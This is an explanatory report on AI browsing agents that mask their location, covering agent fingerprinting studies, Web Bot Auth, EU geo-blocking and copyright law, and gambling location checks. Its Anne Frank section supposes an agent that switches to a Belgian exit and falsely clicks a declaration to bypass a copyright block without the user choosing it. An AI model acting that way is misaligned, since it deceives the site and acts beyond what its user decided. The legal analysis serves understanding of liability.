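Private Relay won't help most agents, because it covers Safari and they generally use other browsers. But its design shows that a service can hide a user's address without changing their apparent country, although Bitdefender sells the two together. An agent researching a medical question needs an address that doesn't lead back to the user's home, and an exit elsewhere in the same country would do. Such an exit would also do for the agent on café Wi-Fi. Only the regional research and the price comparisons need a foreign address. The operator of a cloud agent could likewise restore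 users' apparent location and protect their privacy by giving many users in one country a shared pool of addresses there.

### What a service can still detect

A service enforcing a regional block can begin with lists of known relays. Bitdefender's exit addresses are non-residential, so a site that refuses hosting companies' addresses may well refuse an agent using them. Residential exits are harder to deal with because blocking one also blocks the household that lives there, and the pool keeps changing. IPIDEA advertised 69,000 new addresses a day, about one in ninety of its total, so a list of its exits would have steadily gone out of date.

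Other signals may contradict the IP address. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) recorded what seven agents revealed to a website at the University of California, Davis. The open-source agent Skyvern gave its time zone as New York, while four other agents on the same Mac gave Los Angeles. The cloud agent Manus mostly ran on machines set to universal time, with no fonts installed. ChatGPT Agent sometimes presented its computer as a Mac but pasted text with the Windows shortcut, Ctrl+V. None of these agents was trying to fake a location, so such mismatches are weak evidence of masking.

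The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether a website can recognise an agent. They built a test site where agents could book a flight, shop and reply in a forum. They ran each agent about 1,000 times and collected 546 sessions from undergraduates for comparison. A script on the page recorded 418 features of the browser and computer, such as screen size and fonts, and 50 features of behaviour. The researchers then trained a program, called a classifier, to label each session as human or as a particular agent, and tested it on the fifth of the data they had left out of training.

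The agents' behaviour distinguished them from people. People move the mouse in a continuous path, while all seven agents jumped straight to the spot they clicked. Several pasted their text or filled in the field directly, and those that pressed keys left gaps of a few milliseconds between them. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine how often the classifier's labels are right with the share of each category's cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

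| Evidence used | Tasks seen in training | A task not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Browser and computer | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63–0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93–0.97 |

The perfect score probably overstates the classifier's accuracy. The local agents' browser features largely reflected the laboratory's few computers, whereas the students used their own, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the machines. Behaviour on an unfamiliar task is a more cautious guide to how the classifier would perform on a real website, and in that test it often picked the wrong label. Some of those errors may have confused one agent with another, which matters less if a site only needs to tell agents from people. Wang and colleagues also tested only agents that were not trying to look human, and they expect an arms race as agents improve. The classifier also has no label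 for agents that were not in its training data.

Commercial protection from Cloudflare did worse in the same setting. With its free controls for AI bots switched on, six of the seven agents, all but Manus, still completed the tasks. Cloudflare's paid products might have caught more.

A website can recognise an agent without knowing whether the agent's location is masked. A residential IP address in Munich combined with robotic mouse movements could come from Claude for Chrome on a laptop in Munich, or from a cloud agent in Virginia that rents a residential proxy in Munich.

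Web Bot Auth, an emerging mechanism, lets agents identify themselves with cryptographic signatures like those on requests from OpenAI's cloud browser. These signatures are much harder to fake than the text a browser sends to identify itself. They cover the content of a request and not the address it comes from, so they stay valid when the request passes through a proxy. An operator could therefore sign its requests and still route them through another country.

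The signing scheme is voluntary. Wang and colleagues list Atlas (OpenAI's browser), Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern as agents that do not take part, and operators that do take part can choose which requests to sign. Identifying an agent can also make it easier to block. The researchers think Cloudflare was able to block Manus, which is in its directory of verified bots, because Manus had identified itself. Operators that mainly want to avoid blocks therefore have a reason not to sign their agents' requests.

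## Regional prices and shops that refuse foreign customers

Many online sellers charge different prices in different countries, and VPN companies advertise comparing those prices as a use for agents. Economists call it price discrimination when a seller charges customers different prices for the same thing for reasons other than cost. It works if the seller has some freedom to set prices, can tell customers apart, and can stop those who pay less from reselling to those who pay more. Online sales often meet these conditions, according to *Personalised Pricing* (2025). Subscriptions suit the practice especially well because personal accounts are hard to resell and one more subscriber usually costs the company little, so even a low price in a poorer country brings in money.

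Sellers can also use location to estimate how much competition they face. *Personalised Pricing* gives the example of the office supplier Staples, whose website in 2012 charged less to visitors who appeared to be within 20 miles of a rival's shop. The Wall Street Journal investigated the practice and found that the areas with discounts tended to have higher average incomes.

Barbini (2026), in *Are consumers denied cheaper products from other countries?*, blames some price gaps between countries on manufacturers that restrict where retailers can buy their stock. The Brussels Times' *EU launches battle against territorial supply curbs as consumer choice at stake* reports that the European Commission is consulting on measures against those restrictions that competition law doesn't cover. While the restrictions remain, a customer who wants the lower price may have to order from a foreign shop,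 if it will sell to them.

### How much prices vary with location

*Web Tracking* (2015), a survey of research on online tracking, describes a study that visited 200 vendors' websites over 20 days. The study found price differences of up to 166% depending on the visitor's location.

A price gap can also have an ordinary explanation, such as tax. Mikians, Gyarmati and colleagues (2013), in *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce*, gave 340 people a browser extension that recorded the prices they saw while shopping. The researchers then systematically collected prices at the shops with the most variation, from several locations and with several browser configurations. They could not attribute the gaps to currency, shipping or tax. Because they had chosen shops known to vary their prices, the result is weak evidence of how common the practice was.

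*An Empirical Study on Price Differentiation Based on System Fingerprints* (2017) found that prices differed by location, but it found only isolated differences by the visitor's device and no systematic pattern. Vissers and colleagues looked for air fares that depended on location, browser or browsing history and found none, according to *Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions* (2018). Air fares change for so many reasons that a small effect would be hard to isolate, but this result gives little support to the common belief that a VPN makes flights cheaper.

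*Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions* also describes work by Hannak and colleagues, who found that Expedia and Hotels.com ran experiments that showed different prices to different visitors. An agent that requests a hotel price once from Germany and once from Poland could mistake such an experiment for regional pricing, so it would need to repeat the request several times from each country. These studies are roughly a decade old, so they show that location pricing exists but not how common it is in 2026.

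### What EU law requires of shops

Kluwer Copyright Blog (2018) reports that 38% of consumer-goods retailers and 68% of digital content providers that answered a European Commission inquiry used geoblocking before the EU legislated. *Regulation (EU) 2018/302 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), known as the Geo-blocking Regulation, has applied since 3 December 2018. It protects consumers who live in an EU country or are nationals of one, and businesses established in the EU, when they buy within the EU for their own use. It also binds sellers from outside the EU if they sell in the EU.

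Under Article 3, a shop may not block customers from its website or app because of their nationality or where they live, and may not redirect them to another national version without their explicit consent. If they consent, the version they first asked for must remain easy to reach. A shop may block or redirect customers when a law requires it, but must then explain why in the language of the site they were trying to open.

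Under Article 4, a shop may run separate French and Polish sites with different prices, but it must let a French customer buy from the Polish site on the Polish terms. If the shop doesn't normally deliver to France, it doesn't have to start, and the customer may have to collect the goods in Poland or arrange the transport. Under Article 5, a shop that accepts a type of card can't refuse one because a bank in another EU country issued it, provided the payment passes the security checks and is in a currency the shop accepts.

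The rules differ by product:

| What the customer wants to buy | What the Regulation requires |
|---|---|
| Goods | Sale on local terms, with delivery only where the shop already delivers |
| A hotel room, hire car or event ticket | Sale on local terms |
| Cloud storage or web hosting | Sale on local terms, except by small sellers exempt from VAT |
| E-books, music, games or software supplied online | Access to the site and equal treatment of cards, but not sale on local terms |
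| Film streaming, transport or retail financial services | Nothing, though other EU rules ban discrimination in the sale of many transport tickets |

The Regulation mentions IP addresses as a means of indirect discrimination, but a remotely hosted agent's IP address may not show where its user is. Suppose a French shop refuses all American connections, and the woman in Berlin sends a cloud agent whose browser runs in Virginia. The shop turns away a customer whom Article 3 protects, but nothing in the connection indicates that she is in the EU, so it is unclear whether the shop has broken the rule. If the agent's operator routed the connection through a German IP address and the shop still refused her for being in Germany, the breach would be much easier to show. The shop could still block the agent for being automated, because Article 3 deals only with nationality, residence and place of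 establishment.

Enforcement is uneven. Euronews (2025) reports that penalties range from €26 in some countries to €5 million in others, and that some countries impose criminal liability. The European Court of Auditors (2025) concluded that the Regulation had helped consumers and traders, but that several obstacles still prevented it from being applied correctly and uniformly. TRT World's *Apple, Netflix and beyond* reports that the Commission and national consumer authorities warned Apple, partly because it accepted only payment cards issued in the country where the customer had registered the account.

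The Commission began a full evaluation in February 2025. In *Geo-blocking in the spotlight*, Slaughter and May expects the Commission to consider both stronger enforcement and a wider scope. In its first review, the Commission had warned that extending the rules to audiovisual services could raise prices in some member states. According to MLex's *EU geo-blocking rules open for feedback ahead of 2026 overhaul* (2025), the Commission planned to adopt its evaluation report in the second quarter of 2026.

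### The Valve case

A regional block can break competition law even where the Regulation doesn't apply. Valve runs Steam, a large platform for PC games. Customers who bought certain games from other shops needed a key to activate them on Steam before they could play. Valve supplied publishers with keys that worked only in certain countries, so someone who bought a cheap copy in one country might be unable to activate it in another.

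In January 2021 the Commission fined Valve and five publishers a total of €7.8 million. GamesIndustry.biz's *Valve loses appeal against EU antitrust ruling* names the publishers as Focus Home Interactive, ZeniMax, Koch Media, Capcom and Bandai Namco. Valve's share was just over €1.6 million. Valve argued on appeal that it had only provided a technical function and that the publishers were enforcing valid copyrights.

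The EU's General Court rejected the appeal on 27 September 2023 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Online video games*, press release, 2023). According to Slaughter and May, the court found that Valve had reached an agreement or understanding with each publisher to restrict cross-border sales. The blocks kept cheap copies out of more expensive countries to protect the companies' margins, not their copyright. The court added that copyright does not entitle its owner to demand the highest possible payment. Valve did not appeal again, according to a January 2024 update to *UK*, a note on the case by the law firm Bird & Bird.

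The ruling concerns agreements between companies, within the European market. A seller that decides on its own to charge less in Poland doesn't break the same rule, though a dominant company might break a different one. Neither the ruling nor the Regulation stops an American company from reserving its Indian prices for customers in India.

An agent therefore can't assume that a commercial restriction is lawful just because a shop enforces it. But EU law gives customers a right to buy using their real details. A French customer whom the Polish shop refuses can cite Article 4 or ask for help from the body that each member state must designate for such disputes. Neither requires a false address, which may give the shop a legitimate reason to cancel the order.

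### Looking at a price and buying at it

An agent that only checks a foreign price often needs no proxy, because many shops let any visitor choose a country from a menu. If the agent does use one, the shop infers the wrong location and shows a page meant for visitors in another country, but it hasn't yet sold anything on that basis. The shop's terms may still restrict automated visits.

Buying with the customer's true details lets the seller decide whether to accept the order, even if the agent disguised its location to open the page. If an agent opens a Polish site through a Polish exit address but then enters a French name, address and card, the seller can tell who is buying and, where the law allows, refuse the order.

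If an agent buys with a false address or payment country, it misleads the seller into giving a foreign customer a price reserved for local residents. This takes away the seller's decision about who gets that price. A contract may forbid such purchases even when it permits looking at regional prices, and in some circumstances they may also be unlawful.

In late 2024 an individual YouTube Premium plan cost $13.99 a month in the United States, before any sales tax, and ₹149 (about $1.75) in India. A user in Chicago who paid the Indian price would have saved about $12.25 a month, or $147 a year. If she needed a VPN at $4 a month to get that price, the saving would have fallen by about a third.

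An agent could find both prices with an ordinary search. To buy at the lower one, it would normally need an Indian IP address, a payment method that YouTube accepts in India, and an account that lists India as the user's country. YouTube's terms for paid services forbid users from giving false information to pass as residents of a country where the service is available. In June 2024, subscribers who had used VPNs to sign up in cheaper countries reported that YouTube had cancelled their memberships. Google said it was asking members to update their billing details if their sign-up country did not match the country where they used YouTube.

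The user bears almost all of this risk, and the agent's developer loses nothing if YouTube cancels her plan. She may lose only a few weeks of service on a monthly plan, but she would lose more on a prepaid year. Any action against her wider Google account could also affect her email and photos. If she asked only for the cheapest subscription, she may not know that she has taken a risk.

### Who gains and who pays

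One argument for letting agents shop across borders is that customers save money. Sellers already use location to estimate what a customer will pay, and customers who can see prices elsewhere can better judge whether the local price is reasonable. Comparison alone takes nothing from the seller that it was entitled to keep, though the seller may lose customers who decide the local price is too high. The Valve case also shows that some regional price gaps persist only because companies have unlawfully agreed to protect them.

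Low prices in poorer countries may depend on keeping markets separate, a concern PYMNTS raises about the Valve ruling. Suppose a service costs nothing to provide and has 100 potential subscribers in a rich country who would pay up to $14 a month and 100 in a poor country who would pay up to $2. With separate prices, it earns $1,400 + $200 = $1,600 a month. With a single price, it earns the most by charging $14, which brings in $1,400 and leaves the poor country without the service.

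If a fraction *x* of the rich country's subscribers buy at the poor country's price, each pays $12 less, and revenue falls to $1,600 − $1,200*x*. Once *x* passes one sixth, the company earns more by withdrawing the $2 price. A few people with VPNs don't affect that decision, but a popular agent that bought at the lower price by default might.

The threshold depends heavily on the numbers. If the poor country had 300 potential subscribers instead of 100, the low price would remain worthwhile until half of the rich country's subscribers had switched. Some of those who switch would never have paid $14, so the company loses less from them than calculated. Instead of raising the price, the company could check payment cards more strictly, but the checks would mainly inconvenience migrants and travellers whose cards and addresses don't match.

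Agents mostly remove the work of buying abroad. Someone who wanted the Indian price used to have to find it, set up a connection and work through an unfamiliar checkout, and many people wouldn't bother to save $12. An agent can do the same work for thousands of users. Stan explains that a website can't tell at the network level that two requests made through Bitdefender's tool came from the same prompt. A shop would therefore find it harder to notice one agent collecting its prices country by country. But an agent can't issue itself an Indian bank card, so for now the payment check probably does more than the IP address to keep the two markets apart.

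## Films, books and other works licensed by territory

Copyright is granted country by country, so a work can be free to copy in one country and protected in another. Even in the EU, which has harmonised much of the law, copyright remains what Mondaq calls a bundle of national rights. Ernest Hemingway published *The Old Man and the Sea* in 1952 and died in 1961. The book has been free to copy in Canada since 2012, because Canada at that time protected books for 50 years after the author's death. Germany protects it for 70 years after his death, until the end of 2031. The United States protects books of that age for 95 years from publication, so its protection lasts until the end of 2047. A website that offers the text to readers in both Toronto and Berlin could therefore be infringing copyright only in Germany.

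Owners can also divide the rights to a work by territory, even if it is protected everywhere. A film producer may sell the streaming rights for Germany to one company and those for France to another. The German company pays for exclusivity, so the French one has to block viewers in Germany. That block is a commercial restriction, and the EU's Geo-blocking Regulation doesn't apply to film streaming. If an agent uses a French IP address to open the film for a user in Berlin, it gets the film from a company that has no right to supply it there.

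### Subscribers who travel

A subscriber from Berlin who spends two weeks in Lisbon doesn't need a VPN to keep watching her German catalogue. Under Regulation (EU) 2017/1128, the Portability Regulation, a paid online service for films, sport, music, games or e-books must give her the same content on the same range of devices as at home, at no extra charge, when she visits another EU country. Free services can choose to take part. The law treats her viewing as taking place in Germany, so the service doesn't need Portuguese rights.

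The service has to check where a subscriber lives when she signs up or renews, using no more than two kinds of evidence from a fixed list. An IP address has to be paired with something firmer, such as bank details or an identity card. If the service later has reasonable doubts about where she lives, it may rely on IP addresses alone, but it may record only whether she is connecting from inside or outside her home country.

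The Regulation sets no maximum number of days for a trip, but it covers only temporary stays within the EU and a few associated countries, so it wouldn't help her in New York. It also has no provisions on agents. If she is in Lisbon and asks a cloud agent in Virginia to find a film in her account, the service may refuse the agent or show it the American catalogue. A Portuguese exit address would show the service where she is, while a German one would probably produce the same catalogue but hide her location for no benefit.

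### The Anne Frank manuscripts

The leading European case on copyright and VPNs concerns a free website. Anne Frank's father, Otto, published her diary in 1947 and founded the Anne Frank Fonds in 1963. The Swiss-based Fonds has held the copyright in her works since Otto's death. A separate body, the Anne Frank Stichting, maintains the Anne Frank House in Amsterdam.

Anne Frank died in 1945, so the usual European copyright term of 70 years after the author's death ended for her in 2015. According to ICTRecht's *The Anne Frank Fonds and the limits of copyright online*, an older Dutch rule protected works first published after the author's death for 50 years from publication, and the Netherlands kept existing terms when the EU harmonised copyright terms. Wolters Kluwer's *State-of-the-Art Geo-Blocking is Good Enough, Even if VPNs Enable Circumvention* explains that parts of the manuscripts first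 appeared in a critical edition of 1986. Those parts remain protected in the Netherlands until 2037, but anyone may publish them in Belgium and many other countries.

At the end of September 2021, the Stichting, the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences and a Belgian association put a free scholarly edition of the manuscripts online in Dutch. The association owned the domain name. The site used IP addresses to block visitors from countries where the manuscripts were still under copyright. A visitor in the Netherlands saw a page headed "Access denied", which gave copyright as the reason.

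Visitors from other countries had to pass a second check. The site listed the countries where the works were free and asked visitors to declare whether they were in one of them by clicking a green box for yes or a red box for no. It warned that anyone who made a false declaration was circumventing protection measures and might be liable for infringement. A Dutch reader using a VPN server in Belgium could pass the IP check and then had only to make a false declaration by clicking the green box.

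The Fonds sent a formal demand in November 2021 and then asked the Dutch courts for an urgent order. Article 3(1) of the EU's 2001 InfoSoc Directive gives authors the exclusive right to authorise any "communication to the public" of their work. The Fonds argued that the site communicated the manuscripts to the Dutch public because people in the Netherlands could reach it through a VPN and were the natural audience for a text in Dutch. It suggested stricter alternatives, such as limiting access to subscribers or library terminals. Two courts rejected the claim, finding that the publishers had made reasonable efforts to keep Dutch visitors out. The Dutch Supreme Court then referred three questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

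### Why the publishers did not have to stop every VPN

The EU Court of Justice ruled in *Anne Frank Fonds v Anne Frank Stichting* on 9 July 2026, answering the Dutch judges' first two questions together. The judges had asked whether a website communicates a work only to the countries it is addressed to, and whether a country still counts as reached when people there can access the site only by circumventing a block.

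A communication to the public requires an act of communication and a public that receives it. Putting the manuscripts online was plainly such an act, so the dispute was about whether readers in the Netherlands belonged to the public. The Court started from *VG Bild-Kunst* (2021), which concerned copyright owners who use technical measures to stop other websites from embedding their pictures. It had held that owners who use effective measures show an intention to reach only the visitors of certain sites. The Court applied the same reasoning to a publisher who isn't the copyright owner, so people shut out by the publisher's block are not part of the public if the block is effective.

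This also means that a publisher who knows, or ought to know, that a work is free of copyright in some EU countries but protected in another must use effective technical measures to keep out visitors from the country where it is protected. Otherwise the publisher infringes the copyright there. The block on the Anne Frank site was therefore a legal restriction in practice, although a private body installed it and it protected a private owner's right.

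The Court held that a measure can be effective even if it can be circumvented. A judge has to consider whether the measure suits its purpose, whether another would protect the owner as well with less interference for everyone else, and what the alternatives would cost. The Court thought "state of the art" geoblocking appeared to meet this test. The possibility of using a VPN could not "in itself and in all circumstances" make such a block ineffective. If it did, the Fonds could in effect use its Dutch copyright to control what Belgians could read, although it has no right to control publication in Belgium. Logins and library terminals would keep out more Dutch readers, but they would also deny free access to people entitled to it.

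The two-box declaration failed the test because it relies entirely on visitors answering honestly. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Copyright in the European Union and geo-blocking* (2026), summarises the result as permission to publish online as long as the block is state of the art.

The third question was who would be responsible if a block proved ineffective. The Court answered that the publisher would be, not the company whose VPN the reader used. A person communicates a work by intervening, in full knowledge of the consequences, to give others access they would not otherwise have. The Court described VPNs as lawful technical tools that people may legitimately use. It held that a VPN provider doesn't intervene in this way, even if it knows that some customers use the service to reach protected material.

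### What "state of the art" requires

The Dutch Supreme Court still has to determine whether the publishers' block was state of the art. The site's behaviour gives some reason to doubt it. *CJEU Judgment on Geoblocking & Standards for Knowledge of Foreign Copyright Laws*, by the law professor Trimble, describes a passenger at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport who was refused access, then connected through a VPN server in Belgium and reached the declaration. Trimble points out that newer geoblocking tools no longer rely only on IP addresses, and that a block that relied only on them might not qualify.

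A stricter site could refuse the addresses of known VPN servers, but it would then turn away Belgians who use a VPN for privacy and are entitled to read the manuscripts. The Court's test requires a judge to weigh that loss. *CJEU rules on geo-blocking and VPN use in Anne Frank copyright case* (2026), by De Brauw, the law firm that represented the publishers, advises that the standard will keep pace with technology. If agents make it routine to get round IP checks, a block that was good enough in 2021 may no longer be enough.

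In *Copyright, Targeting and Geo-Blocking*, Smith (2026) welcomes the result but criticises the reasoning. The Court never directly answered whether a publisher has to target a country before that country's copyright applies. British courts do require targeting, and it isn't enough that people there can open the site. The EU judgment implies that a publisher who knows about the foreign copyright and doesn't block access has infringed it, even if the publisher did nothing to attract readers there. Smith also finds it unclear whether the duty applies to websites outside the EU. Trimble is concerned about what a person ought to know, because a large publisher can check copyright terms in 27 countries but someone who posts an old poem on social media probably can't.

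A broad reading of the duty would lead cautious publishers to block more countries, so agents would encounter more blocks. But if the Fonds had won, some of these works would not have been online at all. Wolters Kluwer's *VPNs, Copyright Territoriality, and Why Borders Still Matter Online* cites the scholar Stef van Gompel for a similar point about licensing, that deciding these cases on the possibility of using a VPN would undermine the practice of exploiting works country by country.

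### When the agent finds the way round

The Court had ordinary VPNs in mind, where a person picks a country and the VPN company carries the traffic. Suppose instead that a reader in Amsterdam asks an agent for a passage from the manuscripts. The agent gets the refusal page, switches to a Belgian exit address, clicks the green box and returns the text. The reader didn't choose Belgium and may not know about the block.

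The developer could argue that an agent is also a lawful, general-purpose tool. The user asked for the passage, and the developer had probably never heard of this website. The Court held that a VPN provider's general awareness of misuse isn't enough, and the same could be true of a developer that knows its agents sometimes get round blocks. The InfoSoc Directive also states that merely providing the physical facilities for a communication is not a communication.

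But the Court cleared VPN providers because they do not themselves intervene to give access to a work. In this example, the agent chose the work's website, the route and the answer to the declaration. Without those choices, the reader would not have got past the refusal page. That is close to the Court's description of an act of communication, provided that the agent's choices count as the acts of whoever built or runs it.

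The Court also stressed that the intervention must be deliberate. A developer that designed its agent to get past regional blocks would struggle to deny that its intervention was deliberate. If the model found its own way around the blocks, against the developer's instructions, it is much less clear that the developer knowingly intervened.

There must also be a public, meaning a fairly large number of people. Fetching one passage for one reader would not normally meet this requirement. Jenkins (2026), in *‘You can’t always get what you want’ from a borderless VPN-driven internet*, notes that courts also count people who access a work one after another, so an agent that fetched the passage for thousands of Dutch readers might reach a public over time.

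Whether a developer encourages unlawful use could also matter. Advocate General Rantos, who advised the Court in January 2026, treated a VPN provider as a mere intermediary unless it actively encourages unlawful use, according to Slaughter and May's *CJEU confirms no communication to the public where effective geo-blocking used*. His opinion is not binding, and the Court did not repeat the exception in its answer. A developer that advertised its agent as a way to read books blocked in the user's country would still be in a weaker position than one that did not.

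The Court's answer on VPN providers covers only ineffective blocks, where the publisher is responsible. TorrentFreak's *EU’s Top Court* treats the protection as also covering effective blocks, which seems right for VPN providers, since their role is the same in both cases. The difference could matter for an agent's developer, because when the block is effective, the publisher has not communicated the work to the Dutch public. If anyone has, it is whoever got the text past the block.

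The EU's Digital Services Act draws a similar line. It protects companies that merely carry other people's data from liability for it, as long as they don't start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change its content. A VPN fits this description well, while an agent that decides which page to open and extracts a passage from it fits badly. Losing this protection doesn't by itself make a developer liable.

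The Court has not decided whether a developer is in the same legal position as a VPN provider when its agent decides to bypass a geoblock. The Court's reasoning applies easily to an agent that browses through a VPN its user has switched on. It applies less well as the agent makes more of the choices, and least well where the developer intended the agent to make them.

### Laws against circumvention

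A reader who uses a VPN to get past the block may also be liable. Trimble notes that the judgment doesn't address this. Liability depends partly on laws that prohibit circumventing the technical protection around a work, whether or not the reader otherwise infringes the copyright.

In the EU, Article 6 of the InfoSoc Directive requires member states to provide legal protection against the circumvention of effective technological measures by people who know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that they are circumventing them. The Court accepted in the Anne Frank case that a geoblock is a technological measure and can be an effective one, which strengthens the argument that circumventing it is unlawful. But the Directive defines these measures as ones that copyright owners control, and the Fonds did not install the block on the Anne Frank site and thought it inadequate. The Court also relied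 on an analogy to decide who belonged to the site's public, and a later court might not extend that analogy to make readers liable. A more straightforward case would be a streaming service that blocks viewers because its licence from the copyright owner requires it to.

The knowledge requirement is hard to apply to agents. A user who asked only for a passage from a book may not know that the agent circumvented anything. The agent received a page refusing access on copyright grounds, but the legal test is what a person knew. An operator that finds many such pages in its agents' logs would have difficulty claiming ignorance. An agent that reports the refusal to its user and stops avoids the problem, because the user then makes any later decision to bypass the block.

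Article 6 also requires member states to prohibit products and services that are promoted for circumvention, are designed mainly for it, or have little other commercial purpose. An ordinary VPN has many other uses, so it is unlikely to meet the last two tests. The first depends on how the company advertises its VPN. A company that invites agents to get past "geo-blocks" in general may be referring to shop prices as much as films, and a block that protects only a price isn't a copyright measure. Promising access to a particular foreign film catalogue would be riskier.

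In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing a measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. Circumvention includes avoiding or bypassing the measure without the owner's authority. There is a similar ban on supplying tools for the purpose. Two points are unsettled:

- **Whether an IP check controls access.** The measure must require some information or process, applied with the owner's authority, before it lets anyone in. A geoblock does require an address from the right country. But unlike a decryption key, nobody needs the owner's permission to have such an address. American courts have disagreed even about whether using someone else's password is circumvention.
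- **Whether there must be a link to infringement.** One federal appeals court required such a link in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), and another rejected the requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). This matters to a viewer who only watches a stream, since watching in private is not obviously an infringement.

Unlike the European rule, section 1201 doesn't make civil liability depend on knowledge, although a court can reduce or waive the damages for someone who had no reason to know. An owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. That is modest for one viewer, but if a court held a company responsible for 10,000 such acts by its agents, the total would be between $2 million and $25 million.

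### Orders against VPN companies

A VPN company may have to help stop its customers' infringements even if it isn't liable for them. In France, Article L. 333-10 of the Sports Code lets the owners of sports broadcasting rights ask a court for measures against anyone able to help end serious and repeated piracy. The owners don't have to prove that this person infringed anything. In May 2025, at the request of the broadcaster Canal+, a Paris court ordered NordVPN, ExpressVPN, Proton VPN, Surfshark and CyberGhost to block about 200 domains that carried pirated sport.

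French internet providers already blocked pirate sites, but customers could get around the blocks with a VPN. Unlike the pirate site, the VPN company can often tell which customers are in France. TorrentFreak sees no direct conflict between the French orders and the Anne Frank judgment, because they rest on different rules. It says the orders are contested and may also reach the Court of Justice.

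Lewis Silkin's *Geo-blocking, VPNs and copyright* (2026) reports that in Spain, the football league LaLiga obtained an order requiring two VPN companies to block streams of matches not licensed for Spain. Jenkins notes that Denmark has considered going further by banning the use of VPNs to reach geoblocked streaming content.

These orders bind only the companies they name. If a user in Lyon asks a cloud agent in Virginia to find a stream of a match, the request for the pirate site passes through neither a French internet provider nor one of the five VPNs. But the Sports Code doesn't limit its orders to VPN companies, and the operator of a cloud browser can block a domain at least as easily as a VPN company can. If agents became a common way to reach pirated matches, broadcasters would have good reason to ask a French court for an order against the companies that run the agents.

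## Gambling, trading and other services licensed by place

A bookmaker or exchange usually turns away foreign customers because serving them would break the law, whereas a streaming company does so because of a contract it signed. A New Jersey licence lets a casino take bets from people in New Jersey, but not in Nevada or Germany. In return, the casino accepts duties such as refusing minors, checking where money comes from and turning away people who have asked to be barred from betting. A regulator can enforce these duties only against companies in its jurisdiction. The operator has to know where each customer is to comply with the law.

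New Jersey had to decide where an online bet takes place, because its constitution allowed casinos only in Atlantic City. The New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 2578*, the bill that legalised online casino games, declared that the bet is placed and accepted at the casino's table there, and that only information travels to and from the player. The State of New Jersey's *General requirements for Internet and mobile gaming* accordingly requires the casino's main gaming equipment to be in Atlantic City. The player must also be in New Jersey, unless the state has signed an agreement with the jurisdiction where the player is, as the New Jersey Administrative Code's *Reciprocal agreements* provides.

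### What a betting site checks

New Jersey's rules require a gaming system to detect a player's physical location at login and then as often as the operator's approved plan specifies. The system may not accept bets while the player is in an unauthorised location. An IP address is not accurate enough for this, because location databases put too many American addresses in the wrong state.

Betting companies therefore buy specialised software to check players' locations. When New Jersey's online casinos opened in late 2013, most used GeoComply's. It drew on nearby Wi-Fi networks and phone masts, according to GeoComply's *Internet gambling off to good start in New Jersey*. Even after adjustments, the software wrongly refused about one in ten players who were in the state. GeoComply's *NJ Officially Gets Online Gambling* adds that the software could refuse people because it had too little location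 data or because they were running remote desktop software, which lets someone control a computer from elsewhere.

Regulators have since made that last check more explicit. In Maryland Lottery and Gaming's *Geolocation Systems* (2025), a proposed rule, sports betting companies must be able to detect:

- remote desktop software
- rootkits, which hide programs deep in a device's operating system
- virtualization, which runs a simulated computer inside a real one
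- any other program that the state's gaming commission identifies as able to defeat location checks

A cloud browser usually runs on a remotely controlled virtual machine, so it looks much like the setups Maryland wants betting companies to detect. If a user in Baltimore, who may lawfully bet there, sends a cloud agent to a betting site, the agent's operator can give the browser a Maryland IP address to match her location, but it can't supply the Wi-Fi networks around her. The site would probably refuse the agent even though its apparent location was correct.

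An agent in the user's own browser would do better, because the laptop really is in Maryland. But the agent could still break the rules on who may use an account. The New Jersey Administrative Code requires casinos' terms to forbid a player from letting "any other person" access or use the account. A program may not count as a person, but casinos identify players to know who is betting, and an agent that picks the bets makes that harder. The Code of Massachusetts Regulations bars athletes, coaches and referees from betting on their own sport through another person as a proxy or agent. It is also debatable whether that wording covers software.

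Regulators can punish a gambling operator even when a customer has deceived it about where he is. GGB News' *GIG Fined in New Jersey for Out of State Online Bet* describes a man in Nevada who edited data in his browser so that Hard Rock's online casino placed him in New Jersey. The state fined Gaming Innovation Group, which ran the casino's platform, $25,000. The fine is small, but it gives operators a reason to refuse bets when a customer's location is in doubt.

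### Polymarket and the CFTC

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, such as a candidate winning an election. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, treats many of these contracts as swaps, derivatives that companies may offer to the public only on a registered exchange. Polymarket, based in New York, opened in June 2020 without registering. According to the CFTC's *In the Matter of Blockratize, Inc. d/b/a Polymarket.com*, Polymarket offered more than 900 markets and handled over $130 million in trades. Customers needed only an email address and a username to open an account.

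In January 2022 the CFTC ordered Polymarket to pay a $1.4 million penalty, reduced because the company cooperated. Polymarket neither admitted nor denied the findings, but agreed that by 14 January it would stop offering trading that did not comply with the law.

The settlement order forbids unregistered trading and leaves Polymarket to work out how to prevent it, so having a filter doesn't prove that the company complied. The order doesn't mention geoblocking or IP addresses, although reports often describe the settlement as a promise to block Americans. Lawyers told CoinDesk (2024) that blocking IP addresses alone might not satisfy American regulators. Security experts told the outlet that asking for identification was more reliable, which means that honest users must trust the platform with sensitive data.

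Polymarket moved its main business offshore and barred American users, but some kept trading. The CFTC and the Justice Department opened investigations in 2024, and the FBI searched the home of Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, that November. Both agencies had closed their cases by July 2025, according to Reuters' *US agency is again probing if Polymarket broke 2022 settlement* (2026). Polymarket announced the closures and said a week later that it had bought a licensed exchange, QCEX.

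Polymarket now has an international platform and a separate American exchange, which opened at the end of 2025. *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (Sweet, 2026) reports executives as saying that they keep the two apart. Americans can therefore trade lawfully on the American exchange but not on the international platform.

In April 2026 federal authorities charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an American soldier, with making more than $400,000 on the international platform by using classified information about the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the indictment, he used a VPN with a foreign exit. He has pleaded not guilty. The next month the House Oversight Committee (2026) demanded Polymarket's records on identity checks and geographic restrictions.

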